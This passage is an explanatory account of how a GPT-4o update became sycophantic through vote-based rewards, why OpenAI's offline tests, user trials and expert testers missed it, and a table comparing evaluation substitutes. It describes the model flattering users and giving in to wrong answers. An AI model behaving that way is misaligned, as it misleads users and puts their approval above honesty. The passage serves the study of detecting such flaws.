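The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company hasn't shown how much each change contributed. Votes also come only from users who choose to respond. CausalRM tries to correct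 for this by reweighting, but reweighting wouldn't remove a preference for agreement that most voters share.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in several ways:

- **Offline tests** of mathematics, programming, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured flattery.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
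- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery.

OpenAI weighed the encouraging numbers against the testers' vague doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

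OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between two answers and how much people use the product, so the user trial was not an independent check. If users' votes had taught the model to please people in the moment, a trial that counted votes was bound to give good results. The offline tests depended much less on the votes, but they covered the wrong behaviour. The testers were independent of the votes and looked at the right behaviour, although they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

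A test with known answers would have been the best way to catch the flattery. For example, OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions 500 factual questions, first neutrally and then with the user insisting on a wrong answer. If the old version gave in 10% of the time and the new one 20%, 500 questions would have shown the difference clearly. Users' votes can't influence the result, because the right answers don't depend on what users like.

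Such a test wouldn't cover a user who is angry with a relative or wants to quit their job on impulse. For these cases, the company would have needed careful judges who read whole conversations and answered a specific question, such as whether the model had encouraged something unwise. Counterfactual inputs might have shown that the vote-based reward favoured agreement, but not how the full mixture of rewards would change the policy. RewardBench 2 has no category for flattery, so a similar benchmark probably wouldn't have helped.

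OpenAI had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o and had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of its launch process.

Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for flattery and would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. These changes are sensible, but people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may enjoy flattery as much as everyone else. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than an instant vote, but it still measures what users like.

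### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | Error it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers | Reward for responses that are convincing but wrong | Low per response, but someone has to train a policy first |
| Experts, or raters with more time | Mistakes that hurried raters make | High per response; about 130 responses per policy can reveal a large effect |
| Outcomes checked later | Responses that please people at first and turn out badly | Often little work, but a long wait |
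| Benchmarks of reward models | Wrong rankings in the domains covered | Very low, with no policy to train |
| Reward variance on the policy's own responses | A reward too flat to train on | Very low, with no labels |
| Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs | Reliance on a wrong feature that someone thinks to test | Little computation, but some expert time |
| Simplified equivalent rewards | Errors that shaping hides | Moderate; tested only on small tasks |
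| Trials with users | Faults that users notice and dislike at once | Low for a company with many users |
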